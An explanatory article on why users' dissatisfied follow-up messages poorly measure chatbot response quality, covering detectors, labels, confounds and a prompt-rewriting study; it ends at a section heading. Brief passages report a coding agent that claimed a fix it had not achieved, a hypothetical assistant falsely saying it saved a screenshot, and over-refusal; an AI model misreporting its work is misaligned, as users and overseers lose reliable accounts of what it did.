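# Why user dissatisfaction is a poor proxy for response quality

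## What a dissatisfied turn is and what can cause it

A dissatisfied turn, which some research papers abbreviate to DSAT, is a message showing that a user is unhappy with the previous response from a chat assistant such as ChatGPT. Developers and researchers collect these messages in bulk, partly because asking users for ratings can disrupt them, as Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) point out in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. Many then treat the message as a sign that the assistant answered badly or that the user wrote a poor prompt.

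Sarkar, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational User-AI Intervention*, write a conversation as C = {u₁, m₁, …, uₙ, mₙ}, where uᵢ is the user's i-th turn and mᵢ is the model's response to it. For example, a user might type "Write a birthday message for my sister" (u₁), get four rhyming stanzas (m₁), and reply "No, way too long, she'd never read that" (u₂). The dissatisfied turn is u₂, which complains about m₁, the response to u₁. A user's opening message can't be a dissatisfied turn because there is no earlier response to complain about. A user who dislikes the last response and closes the window without replying also leaves no dissatisfied turn.

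A dissatisfied turn can be a single word. In a dataset that *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) analysed, a user asked for an Instagram bio for a shop selling Apple Watches and replied to the draft with "SHORTER". The paper treats dissatisfaction as an emotional reaction to a response that the user perceives as failing their intent, preferences or needs. Response quality is how well the response serves the request by some standard other than the user's reaction, such as a rubric, an expert's judgement or a test. Dissatisfaction and poor quality often occur together, but either can occur without the other.

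### What developers do with these messages

One use of user complaints is to find failures worth studying. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a factuality test built from ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI uses the flags to select the conversations and grades the answers separately. In a similar OpenAI test in May 2026, GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on flagged conversations. The system card cautions that error rates on flagged cases should be far higher than in ordinary use.

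*TRACE* (2026) automates the choice of which sessions to investigate for agents, assistants that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. A detector looks for signs of dissatisfaction in each session. It multiplies each sign's weight (1 for explicit signs, 0.8 or 0.5 for implied ones) by its confidence in that sign, and the highest result becomes the session's score. Sessions that score at least 0.7, or that contain any explicit sign, go on to root-cause analysis. The explicit signs include both a thumbs-down and a failed database query, which is a system fault rather than a user's reaction.

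Companies also score products this way. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, list "User sends dissatisfied follow-up" among the measures for their coding model Composer. This measure fell by 3.13% in a live comparison of two versions.

The same team turns user responses into training signals, and can ship a retrained model as often as every five hours. In a slower process, *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to find 27,711 dissatisfied utterances among 628,467 in a public chat log. It marked the response before each complaint as the worse of a pair and had GPT-4 write a better one to suit the user's apparent wishes, which produced 20,281 training examples. Because some of those wishes were harmful, it also instructed GPT-4 to keep the new response safe. Without that instruction, users'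 anger at refusals would train the model not to refuse.

Developers train a reward model to predict how good a response is, then use it to steer the training of other models. If every response that draws a complaint is labeled bad in its training examples, the reward model learns to rate such responses as bad. An LLM judge is a language model that scores or compares responses in place of a human rater.

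Judges can assess a response independently of the user's mood, but they also make mistakes. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in good answers and had models repair them, once with simulated user feedback and once without. In cases where only the repair made with feedback worked, the judge preferred it just 54.6% of the time when the stronger of two models did the repairs, and 80.9% of the time when the weaker model did.

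### Two public logs

Companies seldom release their chat logs, so most outside studies of dissatisfied turns use two public collections. One of them, *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), contains one million conversations with 25 models, gathered between April and August 2023. The users came to a free website to try out models, either one at a time or two side by side. Nearly half of the conversations are with Vicuna-13B.

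For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to share their transcripts. They released 1,039,785 conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. About 59% of these end after the first response, so they cannot contain a dissatisfied turn, however bad that response was.

Liu and colleagues consider WildChat closer to people's real needs, since LMSYS-Chat-1M users mainly used it to evaluate models. Both logs are old. A newer WildChat release runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge, irregular spikes in its later traffic and kept only the conversations from before September 2024. Findings from either log therefore describe how people reacted to models much weaker than today's, which probably gave them more poor answers to complain about.

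### Why users complain

Sarkar and colleagues, who studied the rewriting of users' prompts, name four sources of dissatisfaction. One is an underspecified prompt, which leaves out information the assistant needs. Their example consists only of the words "Ruleta Casino", Spanish for casino roulette. The user might want the rules, the odds, a program that simulates the wheel or somewhere to play. An assistant that guesses wrong can write a competent answer and still annoy the user.

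Sometimes no wording would have satisfied the user. Someone who asks a text-only chatbot to take a screenshot has an unfounded expectation, a belief that the system can or will do something it cannot. The best available response is an honest technical refusal, which declines because the system lacks the ability or the information. Whether the expectation is unfounded depends on the product, since agents that operate a computer do take screenshots.

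A poor answer can also cause dissatisfaction. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a coding agent that reported pushing a fix for a failing check on Windows. After more attempted repairs, the user wrote "still failing in CI", meaning that the automated build and test system still rejected the code. Anyone could verify this complaint by repeating the test. Users were dissatisfied in 40.28% of the messages in the study's collection, against 17.90% in a comparison sample. Part of the gap arises because the collection includes the messages in which users first challenged the agent. Without those, the figure is 30.71%. Neutral messages were the largest group even in the full collection, so many users with good reason to complain continue without complaining.

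The fourth source is the safety refusal, where the assistant declines a request on grounds of harm, law or policy. Sarkar and colleagues give the example "watch wicked online for free", which an assistant may refuse because helping might break its guidelines. The refusal is justified if the stated policy calls for it, and an over-refusal if the policy allows the request. The user may send the same irritated reply in both cases.

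Users can also be wrong about the facts. For example, a user who asks for the capital of Australia and is correctly told "Canberra" might reply "Wrong, it's Sydney". Others change their minds or mention a requirement late. Don-Yehiya and colleagues cite a person who asked for a pasta recipe and only afterwards said it should be vegan. They had a model check whether each piece of critical feedback held a usable lesson for everyone who might ask the same question. Only 47.9% passed, and the rest either concerned one person's wishes or gave a developer nothing general to act on. A human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of a sample of the model's verdicts.

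These causes can overlap. Suppose a user asks a text-only assistant for "a screenshot of the page" without saying which page, and the assistant replies that it has saved one. The prompt is vague, the user expects something the assistant can't do, and the answer is false. A truthful answer would fix the worst of these faults but might still annoy the user. Even in milder cases, it can be hard to divide blame between the user and the assistant. Liu and colleagues quote the follow-up "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" Perhaps the user should have asked for labels at the start, or perhaps the assistant should have included them without being asked.

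The complaint usually doesn't reveal the cause of the dissatisfaction either. *MonitrLLM* (2026) paired 194 conversations with users' notes on the outcome. Most of the 45 failures could be identified only by reading the note alongside the transcript, and even then 11 were labelled "dissatisfaction unspecified". The ratings were also a poor guide to how serious the fault was. Conversations with factual errors averaged 3.57, higher than the 2.80 for those in which the assistant had misread the request. The groups are small (7 and 15 conversations), but the order makes sense because a user notices a misreading at once and may never notice a false fact.

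### What counts as a confound

A confound is something an investigator can mistake for what they want to infer, because it also changes the measured signal. Whether a cause of dissatisfaction is a confound depends on the investigator's question.

When researchers use dissatisfaction to judge whether a prompt was at fault, poor answers are a confound, because a bad answer to a clear prompt produces the same complaint as a muddled prompt. Unfounded expectations and refusals are also confounds. Sarkar and colleagues faced this problem, and they concede that dissatisfaction "does not uniquely stem from sub-optimal prompts".

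If the question is whether the response was good, poor answers are the cause to measure, and the confounds are expectations, refusals, prompts, and users' factual mistakes and changes of mind. A product team that wants to know whether customers understand what its assistant can do would instead look for the screenshot requests and treat wrong answers as a confound.

No single way of cleaning a log therefore suits every study. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) sampled 100,000 English WildChat conversations after dropping those that ended in an immediate refusal and those with adversarial or explicit tags. This filter makes sense for studying how ordinary exchanges go wrong, but it removes much of the evidence needed to study refusals.

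### How the mix of requests moves the rate

The trouble is easiest to see in the overall dissatisfaction rate, the number a dashboard would show. Sort requests into types, and let sₖ be the share of requests of type k and dₖ the fraction of those requests that draw a dissatisfied turn. The overall rate D is then

D = Σₖ sₖ · dₖ

and it can rise because users are unhappier with some type of request (a change in d) or because they send more of the requests that usually disappoint (a change in s).

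Two hypothetical assistants each receive 1,000 requests. A request is "impossible" if the assistant cannot fulfill it and "disallowed" if the assistant's policy forbids fulfilling it.

| Request type | A: requests | A: dissatisfied | B: requests | B: dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 800 | 10% (80) | 940 | 15% (141) |
| Impossible | 120 | 80% (96) | 40 | 85% (34) |
| Disallowed | 80 | 90% (72) | 20 | 95% (19) |
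| All | 1,000 | 24.8% (248) | 1,000 | 19.4% (194) |

Assistant A does better than B on every type of request but worse overall, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. Of A's 248 dissatisfied turns, 168 follow impossible or disallowed requests, compared with 53 of B's 194. A's users might ask for more impossible things because its maker advertises it more boldly, which has no bearing on how well A answers.

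A manager who saw only the bottom row would tell A's engineers to improve its answers. If those improvements halved dissatisfaction with ordinary requests to 5%, A's total would fall to 20.8%, still above B's. Calculating both assistants' rates for the same mix of requests removes the reversal, but this requires sorting the requests by type.

The numbers are invented, but real logs also differ in their mix. Zhao and colleagues report that OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 6.05% of user turns in WildChat and 3.08% in a small sample of LMSYS-Chat-1M. Their classifier put 61.9% of opening English prompts in WildChat under writing help and 6.7% under coding, while Zheng and colleagues found that most questions in LMSYS-Chat-1M concerned coding and software. The comparison is rough because the methods differ, but *WildVis* (2024) also found distinct clusters of topics in the two logs. The mix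 can also shift within a log. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) found that adversarial and explicit prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M are concentrated early in sessions.

Cursor's 3.13% drop comes from an A/B test, in which a company randomly assigns traffic to two versions, so both should receive much the same mix of requests. This makes it stronger evidence that the new version caused the drop than a comparison of two products or two logs would be. But the test doesn't show whether users complained less because the code was better or because the new version refused fewer of their requests.

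## Detecting dissatisfied turns and sorting them by cause

Chat logs are too large for people to read in full. To build WildFeedback, Shi and colleagues searched 148,715 conversations with more than one user message. Teams working at this scale give a language model each conversation and a rubric, a list of signs that a user is pleased or displeased, and have the model identify which signs appear.

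SPUR (Lin et al., 2024) derives the rubric from examples. It repeatedly prompts GPT-4 to generalise from conversations that users rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, producing one list of signs of satisfaction and another of signs of dissatisfaction. A model then scores new conversations against both lists. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) includes a scoring prompt of this kind. The model must list the criteria the conversation meets, choose between satisfied and dissatisfied, give its confidence from 0 to 1 and add a one-sentence reason.

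SPUR scores whole conversations, but finding a dissatisfied turn requires classifying single messages. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) compared several methods on single messages and found that SPUR did relatively badly, perhaps for that reason.

### The WildFeedback labels

Shi and colleagues kept SPUR's criteria with minor changes and had GPT-4o apply them to every user turn. The nine satisfaction labels include thanks, praise, friendly jokes, following the assistant's advice, and "Getting There", for when a user finds the answer better but still not right. A turn can carry several labels, so a "Getting There" turn may also count as dissatisfied.

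Nine more labels give reasons why a user was dissatisfied with a turn. The percentages below show how often human annotators chose each one. The last column shows whether the label describes the answer, the user, or a problem that could lie with either.

| Label | When it applies | Share | Describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision | The user asks for a changed answer or keeps asking much the same thing | 50.4% | Either |
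| Factual Error | The user points out a mistake or contradiction | 18.6% | Answer |
| Negative Feedback | The user is openly annoyed, frustrated or angry | 9.6% | Either |
| Style | The user would prefer another length, format or tone | 7.0% | Either |
| Insufficient Detail | The user wants something more specific or useful | 5.5% | Answer |
| Unrealistic Expectation | The user expects too much and won't accept the assistant's limits | 4.8% | User |
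| Ignored | The user suggests that the answer missed the request entirely | 3.9% | Answer |
| No Engagement | The user doesn't respond to the assistant's question or suggestion | 0.2% | User |
| Lower Quality | The user finds the service worse than other tools | 0% | Either |

About 28% of the annotators' labels describe the answer, 5% describe the user, and 67% could describe either. Most of that 67% are Revision labels. One user replied "SHORTER" to a draft Instagram bio without having mentioned length before, but another might send the same word after an assistant exceeded a stated limit. The Style label is ambiguous in the same way, and the Negative Feedback label covers anger from any cause.

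Even the labels that describe the answer record only what the user alleges. GPT-4o is instructed to judge each turn "solely based on the turn's User utterance", so it has no instruction to check whether the answer was wrong. The user who insists that Sydney is Australia's capital gets the same Factual Error label as a user who corrects a real mistake.

Unrealistic Expectation comes closest to what this reference calls an unfounded expectation, but it is narrower. If a user asks a text-only chatbot for a screenshot, learns that it can't take one and moves on, the label doesn't apply because the user has accepted the limit. The 4.8% therefore probably undercounts unfounded expectations. It also rests on few cases. The published percentages fit a total of 415 labels, 20 of which would be Unrealistic Expectation.

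No label is specific to refusals. An angry reply to a safety refusal might go under Negative Feedback or Ignored, under Revision if the user repeats the request, or under Unrealistic Expectation if the labeller treats the policy as one of the assistant's limits. Counting complaints about refusals therefore also requires looking at the assistant's response.

The same prompt also requires GPT-4o to describe how each turn relates to the one before it, which helps somewhat in identifying underspecified user prompts. One option, "Refinement", is for turns where the user repeats or sharpens an unclear instruction. Dissatisfaction is more likely to result from the user's own prompt when a turn is marked both Revision and Refinement than when it is marked Revision alone.

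### How often users give feedback

Most follow-up messages give little indication of whether the user liked the answer. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) sampled 10,000 follow-ups from WildChat and classified them with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. The model labelled about 82% neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. The team then read 200 of the messages. About 86% of the neutral ones were new requests unrelated to the previous answer, and the rest were relevant follow-up questions. The negative and positive labels were mostly right, although some complaints followed correct refusals.

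The proportions depend heavily on what counts as feedback. For their training data, Peng and colleagues switched to five levels of satisfaction and treated an engaged follow-up question as mildly positive. They also searched the neutral messages for likely signs of approval. Going by their figures, the resulting dataset has about 2.4 negative messages for every positive one, compared with 17 to 1 in the first count.

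Liu and colleagues defined negative feedback more broadly. They counted turns in which the user tells the assistant it is wrong, with or without a correction, rephrases the request, or asks for information the answer left out. In 34 WildChat conversations they labelled by hand, 30 of the 34 second user turns contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 turns from the fifth onwards. The sample is small, and a few long conversations could account for many of those later turns. Still, depending on the definition, feedback can appear in very few turns of the same public log or in almost all of them, so a dissatisfaction rate means little unless the definition is given with it.

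### How accurate the detectors are

Researchers usually test a detector against human annotators, who must first agree among themselves. They often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of turns on which two annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. If two annotators each mark 20% of turns, they would agree on 68% by chance, mostly by both leaving a turn unmarked. If they actually agree on 85%, kappa is about 0.53.

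Shi and colleagues' annotators agreed less on dissatisfaction (0.54) than on satisfaction (0.70). Two members of Liu's team compared their labels on about 54 conversations. Their kappa was 0.70 for whether a turn contained feedback, 0.74 for whether feedback was positive, negative or absent, and 0.60 when they also had to choose among the four kinds of negative feedback.

Language models did worse. Liu and colleagues prompted GPT-4o-mini, a small and now dated model, to label every turn after the first in their fully annotated conversations. Of the turns it flagged as feedback of any kind, 61.1% contained feedback (precision), and it flagged 35.9% of all feedback turns (recall).

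Together these figures show how far a raw count falls short. The number of correct flags equals both the flagged count times precision and the true count times recall, so:

true count / flagged count = precision / recall = 0.611 / 0.359 ≈ 1.7

If the detector flags 1,000 turns, 611 contain feedback and 389 do not. The log holds about 1,700 feedback turns in total, so the detector has missed nearly 1,100. In the WildFeedback study, GPT-4o had better precision (83.3%) and recall (48.4%) for dissatisfied turns, but there were still about 1.7 times as many dissatisfied turns as it flagged.

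The ratio of actual to flagged dissatisfied turns depends on the detector. Liu and colleagues also tried an earlier team's prompt on the same conversations and got 76.0% precision and 27.0% recall, which puts the true count at 2.8 times the flagged count. Switching from that prompt to their own would raise the number of flags by about 65%, even though the conversations were the same. A company that updates its detector could easily mistake this increase for a decline in its product.

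A detector's precision also varies between logs. It falls where feedback is rarer, because the detector raises about as many false alarms but has fewer real cases to find. Analysts can correct for this by checking a sample of each new log by hand.

Scaling up the number of detected complaints doesn't correct the mix of causes, because the detector may miss some kinds more often than others. If a log contains 100 complaints about errors and 100 about style, and the detector catches 60 of the first and 20 of the second, complaints about errors will seem to make up 75% of the total instead of half. Sorting adds more mistakes. GPT-4o-mini chose the correct label for 49.0% of turns when using the six detailed labels (positive, no feedback and the four negative kinds).

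Detectors look better when tested on selected excerpts. GPT-4o-mini's recall was 69.2% on three-message snippets that always ended in feedback. Its precision was 100%, but every snippet contained feedback, so false positives were impossible.

### Checking detectors against users' own reports

Annotators can only agree on what a message appears to express, which may differ from what its writer felt. Saito and colleagues avoided this problem by using a dataset in which ChatGPT users had marked the responses that dissatisfied them. They counted a message as dissatisfied if it came straight after a marked response. Of the 824 messages they collected from 107 English dialogues, 17.8% were dissatisfied.

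They tested whether a model could pick out those messages from four kinds of input: the assistant's response alone, the user's message alone, the two together, or the user's message together with the user's previous one. They tried three approaches:

- They trained small language models called BERT on part of the data.
- They prompted GPT-5.1 to classify each case, with no examples or with two.
- They used anomaly detection, which converts each text into numbers and looks for cases unlike the rest.

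The score, AUPRC, summarises a detector's precision across its ranking of messages from most to least suspicious. Random ordering would score 17.8%, the share of dissatisfied messages. The table shows the best result for each kind of input, always from BERT-small, alongside the results for GPT-5.1 without examples and the strongest anomaly detector.

| Method | Response | Message | Response and message | Previous and current message |
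|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 32.0% | 33.1% | 33.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.1, no examples | 20.3% | 25.9% | 19.9% | 23.7% |
| Best anomaly detector | 26.2% | 20.0% | 27.5% | 32.8% |

The best score is still weak, at about 15 points above chance. GPT-5.1 did little better than chance when it read the response and the user's reply together, which is close to how many detectors work in practice. In one of its mistakes, the user pasted in a line of code after the assistant had explained how to write a search function, and GPT-5.1 apparently mistook the change of direction for dissatisfaction.

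Comparing a user's message with their previous one raised the anomaly detector's score from 20.0% to 32.8%. The cases that gained from this comparison averaged 10.4 words, against 27.6 for those that scored high without it, and departed further from the user's earlier style. A curt message may therefore be a clue to dissatisfaction only when the user had been writing in full sentences.

The dataset is small, and scores varied by several points between random splits. The labels also make the task harder than finding dissatisfied turns in the usual sense. A user might dislike an answer and politely ask about something else, leaving nothing in the message for even a better model to detect.

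Dissatisfied turns are much easier to detect when users have to explain what was wrong. *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (2022) describes a classifier trained on conversations in which users had to write feedback whenever they saw a bad reply. Including the user's next message raised its accuracy, averaged over satisfied and dissatisfied cases, from about 75% to 95%. On conversations with ordinary users, who could continue without giving feedback, the extra message raised a related score only from 64.8% to 71.2%.

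### OpenAI's interaction-quality classifier

OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) is the largest published use of follow-up messages to measure satisfaction. It applied automated classifiers to a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations, and one classifier labeled each interaction Good, Bad or Unknown based on the user's next message. Good interactions were about three times as common as Bad ones in late 2024, according to Solveo's summary of the research, *How People Actually Use ChatGPT?*. By mid-2025 they were more than four times as common, according to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025).

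In Peng's first count of WildChat, negative messages instead outnumbered positive ones 17 to 1. OpenAI's data are newer and come from a different group of users, but differing definitions probably explain part of the gap, since Peng's ratio changed a lot when the team changed its categories.

The validation of OpenAI's classifier is weak. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT* points out that the researchers used 149 WildChat conversations and that the human annotators' kappa for interaction quality was just 0.13. Their kappa for conversation topic was 0.46. The annotators agreed too little about which interactions went well for their labels to establish whether the classifier is right.

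The classifier may still pick up broad differences between groups, even if it is unreliable on single conversations. Random errors tend to cancel out over a large sample, though errors that consistently favour one group don't. Chatterji and colleagues, quoted in National Review, say that "Asking" messages, which seek information or advice, scored higher than others both on the classifier and in users' direct feedback.

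The ratio of Good to Bad was about 7 to 1 for self-expression, such as personal reflection and play, but about 2 to 1 for multimedia and for technical help. ChatGPT may have been worse at technical questions, but people who run faulty code also find out quickly and return with the error message, while someone talking about a bad day has no comparable test. Users may also request images or other media that the product cannot produce. The rise in the ratio over time is also hard to interpret, because users may have changed what they asked for while the models improved.

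### What people complain about

Researchers get more detail by asking people directly than by reading their follow-up messages. Gan, Held and Yang (2026), in *Putting HUMANS first*, had 776 people each hold a voice conversation of up to ten minutes with one of seven AI models, then rate it and explain their ratings. Of the 741 who left comments, 621 expressed some dissatisfaction or suggested an improvement. GPT-5.2 summarised these comments, drew up 25 categories and assigned each comment to one or more. The table gives a selection.

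| Complaint | Share of the 621 |
|---|---|
| Robotic or unnatural speaking style | 42.8% |
| Failure to carry out the task | 23.7% |
| Slow responses | 23.0% |
| Stilted conversation | 18.8% |
| Overlong answers | 17.2% |
| Misunderstood intent | 13.2% |
| Poor speech recognition | 8.7% |
| Incorrect or unreliable information | 4.7% |
| Too agreeable | 2.3% |

In 56.7% of the comments, participants complained about at least one conversational fault (robotic speech, stilted flow or overlong answers). Complaints about false information were far less common than in WildFeedback, where Factual Error made up 18.6% of labels. Participants were mostly following scenarios the researchers had given them, so they may have had little reason to check the facts.

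The most common complaint was not the one most closely tied to satisfaction. Of the dimensions measured, participants' overall ratings correlated most strongly with how well the assistant achieved their goals (0.78) and the quality of its responses (0.77), and least with naturalness (0.63). GPT-4o-audio earned the highest overall rating even though it drew the most complaints about delay, which 38.6% of its dissatisfied users mentioned. A developer who ranked problems by the number of complaints could therefore start with one that users tolerated.

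These shares can't be read as rates for everyday use. Participants saw instructions on the rating page to be critical and save the top score for outstanding experiences, and they received extra pay for feedback. Some complaints had little to do with the answer. One participant was unhappy that the assistant couldn't find a cheap flight on the chosen day, but had declined its offers to check another date or add money to the payment card. Gan and colleagues present the comment as an example of task failure, though perhaps no assistant could have found that flight.

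In *Emotional Strain and Frustration in LLM Interactions in Software Engineering*, Martinez Montes and Khojah (2025) surveyed 62 engineers in industry and academia. The engineers described four triggers of frustration: repeated errors or invented information, misunderstood intent, answers that ignored personal preferences, and the model's limits. Several were only annoyed by a first mistake but became frustrated when the model kept making it after they had corrected it or reworded the prompt. A heated complaint may therefore be about earlier responses as well as the latest one.

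One engineer said low expectations made them less frustrated, especially on difficult tasks. Others felt disappointed or guilty and often blamed themselves for not writing the right prompt. Such users may never complain, and their self-blame doesn't prove that the prompt was at fault.

When the researchers asked the 62 engineers what they usually did after an unexpected answer, 41 said they changed the prompt and tried again, and only 12 said they gave the model feedback. For most of these engineers, a reworded request would be the only trace of dissatisfaction in a log.

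## Rewriting the prompts that preceded dissatisfied turns

Many users reword a request after a bad answer, so a developer might have a model reword the request before answering it. Sarkar and colleagues tested this on WildChat conversations. With their best model, the answers to the reworded prompts beat the logged answers about 80% of the time. The researchers conclude that rephrasing ineffective prompts can get better answers. But the new answers also came from different, mostly newer models, so we can't tell from the study how much of the improvement came from the rewriting.

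### How the study works

The study gives two jobs to language models. A rewriter restates the user's prompt, and a chatbot answers it. The team finds a dissatisfied turn, uₖ, and steps back to the prompt before it, uₖ₋₁. They give the rewriter this prompt, the earlier conversation (Hₖ₋₁) and a fixed set of instructions (P). The chatbot then answers the rewritten prompt:

u′ₖ₋₁ = rewriter(uₖ₋₁, Hₖ₋₁, P)

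m′ₖ₋₁ = chatbot(u′ₖ₋₁, Hₖ₋₁)

The aim is for the new answer to be at least as good as the one in the log. In symbols, this is Q(m′ₖ₋₁) ≥ Q(mₖ₋₁), where Q is some measure of quality, mₖ₋₁ is the answer in the log, and the prime marks new text.

Neither model receives the complaint. If the user typed "Write a birthday message for my sister" and later objected to the length, the rewriter would have to predict that the user wanted a short message. This makes the test realistic, because a product that rewrites prompts must also do so before the user complains.

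The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, reads the earlier conversation and two possible endings, one with the original prompt and logged answer and the other with the rewritten prompt and new answer. It rates which ending is better on a five-point scale, where the middle score is a tie. The team randomised the order of the endings. The judge doesn't see the complaint either, so a win means only that GPT-4o preferred the new ending. The new answer may still have the fault that annoyed the user. For example, a six-stanza birthday message could beat a four-stanza one that the user found too long.

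The conversations are non-toxic, in English and at least three turns long, and each contains at least one dissatisfied turn. The team reused the WildFeedback rubric to find those turns. Shi and colleagues had measured a kappa of 0.50 between GPT-4o's dissatisfaction labels and those of human annotators. If the labels were as precise here as in that study, about one in six turns labeled dissatisfied was mislabeled.

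The team then sorted the conversations by domain (the topic) and intent (what the user was trying to do) and kept the five most common combinations:

- seeking information about software and web development (2,397 conversations)
- creating software (1,459)
- creating writing or journalism (376)
- seeking information about technology (349)
- seeking information about math and logic (346)

Software makes up 78% of these 4,927 conversations, far more than coding's share of WildChat as a whole, so the overall results mostly describe requests for programming help.

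### Allowing for other causes of dissatisfaction

Sarkar and colleagues knew that unclear prompts weren't the only cause of complaints, but they didn't sort the conversations by cause. They tried to design a procedure that would help when an unclear prompt had caused the complaint and do little harm when something else had.

As a safeguard, the rewriter can leave a prompt unchanged. It first labels the prompt NO MOD (already good), SOME MOD or HEAVY MOD, and writes a new version only for the last two. This should work when a user asks for the capital of Australia and then disputes the correct answer, because the question needs no improvement.

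However, the rewriter judges whether a prompt could be better, which doesn't show whether the prompt caused the complaint. It might add the page and image format to a request for a screenshot, even though a text-only chatbot can't take screenshots however the request is worded. It might also clarify a slightly vague coding question when the user was complaining about a bug in the answer. Sarkar and colleagues don't report how many prompts received NO MOD or whether people agreed with those decisions.

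The rewriter must also keep the user's intent, because otherwise a rewrite could win by replacing a hard request with an easy one. But if the original request was impossible, a faithful rewrite will be too, and if the new answer wins, it may only be because the new chatbot explained its limits more clearly.

The team's remaining aim was to avoid making other conversations worse. Testing this requires separate results for each cause of dissatisfaction, but the paper breaks its results down only by topic and intent, conversation length and model. GPT-4o's new answers lost 19% of the time, and readers can't tell from the published figures whether those losses were concentrated among, for example, users who had met a refusal. The Unrealistic Expectation label in the WildFeedback rubric could have given at least a partial breakdown. Pooling the causes also makes any benefit from rewriting unclear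 prompts look smaller.

### The win rates

In the main experiment, each of five models answered the prompts it had rewritten. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the new ending won. Ties never exceeded 2.8%, so nearly all the other comparisons were losses.

| Group | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Llama-3-70B | Llama-3-8B | Ministral-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, seeking information | 80.1% | 71.8% | 58.9% | 33.8% | 41.8% |
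| Software, creating | 78.8% | 68.7% | 50.8% | 31.7% | 43.4% |
| Writing, creating | 73.3% | 72.6% | 62.4% | 46.7% | 46.5% |
| Technology, seeking information | 86.8% | 79.5% | 74.3% | 55.8% | 43.1% |
| Math and logic, seeking information | 79.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% | 39.9% | 40.8% |

GPT-4o won 79.6% of its comparisons overall. Its lowest rate was for writing, and Sarkar and colleagues suggest this may be because tastes in writing vary more. Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, won only 36.5%. When it did both jobs, the judge usually chose the ending the user had complained about.

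To find out whether the small models were bad at rewriting or at answering, the team had GPT-4o answer their rewrites:

| Rewriter | Chatbot | New ending wins |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B | 36.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o | 58.9% |
| Ministral-3B | Ministral-3B | 42.6% |
| Ministral-3B | GPT-4o | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 79.6% |

Switching the chatbot to GPT-4o raised the win rate of Llama-3-8B's rewrites by 22 points and of Ministral-3B's by 24. The team concludes that small models can rewrite prompts effectively, but acknowledges that part of the gain reflects GPT-4o's strength as a chatbot. To support that conclusion, the team would need to know how often GPT-4o wins when it answers the users' original prompts. If it won 70% of the time, for example, both small models' rewrites would have made its answers worse.

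The three rows with GPT-4o as the chatbot are the study's best evidence that wording matters, because the chatbot stays the same while the win rate ranges from 58.9% to 79.6% depending on which model rewrote the prompt. But these rates only compare the rewriters with one another. They don't show whether GPT-4o's rewrites improved on what users typed or the small models' rewrites made it worse. Each rewriter also determined which prompts to leave unchanged, so the three rates may cover somewhat different prompts.

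For every model except Ministral-3B, the new endings did better in longer conversations:

| Model | Under five turns | Five turns or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.3% | 83.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68.2% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 56.1% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 34.5% | 42.2% |
| Ministral-3B | 43.9% | 39.3% |

The team's explanation is that a longer history gives the rewriter more information about what the user wants. That is plausible, but the chatbot receives the same history. A newer chatbot might make better use of a long conversation than the models in the log did, which would raise the win rate even if the rewriter contributed nothing.

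These figures also show that the comparisons overrepresent longer conversations. GPT-4o's rates of 78.3% and 83.0% average to 79.6% only if about 28% of its comparisons came from longer conversations, which make up just 17.5% of the 4,927 conversations. Prompts marked NO MOD may explain the difference, or longer conversations may each have contributed several dissatisfied turns.

### Can the judge be trusted?

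GPT-4o judged its own answers in the experiment that produced the 80% figure. Shi and colleagues warn that models used as judges tend to favour their own answers and longer answers.

The judge also read each answer beneath the prompt that produced it. Suppose the rewriter turns "Ruleta Casino" into a request for a beginner's guide to the rules and odds of roulette. A guide would then look like the right answer, even if the user had wanted somewhere to play. The judge was told to infer the user's goals from the earlier conversation, but there is little to infer them from near the start of a conversation, and the prompts chosen for rewriting came, on average, between the second and fourth turns, depending on the group.

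Sarkar and colleagues checked the judge against human ratings of 100 conversations. Five of the authors rated 40 conversations each, which gave every conversation two ratings to average. The humans were much less decisive than GPT-4o:

| Score | GPT-4o | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| One ending much better | 82% | 12% |
| Equally good or bad | 0% | 23% |

The team dropped the cases that humans had scored as equal and reduced the remaining scores to wins and losses. On these, agreement between the humans and GPT-4o was 0.61 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. If both had called 80% of the cases wins, an alpha of 0.61 would mean they agreed on about 88% of all the cases.

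This reasonably supports GPT-4o's choice of winner when people can see a difference. It doesn't support the size of the win rate, because GPT-4o also picked a winner in every case where people saw no difference. If humans had preferred the new ending in 80% of the 77 cases where they saw a difference, that would be only 62 of all 100. The paper reports the humans' agreement with GPT-4o but no separate human win rate.

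Some of the ties in the human judgments arose because code is hard to judge by eye. The team found it "often next to impossible" to tell which of two pieces of code was better without running them. The human check is therefore weak for most of the sample, which concerns software.

### Did the rewrites keep the user's intent?

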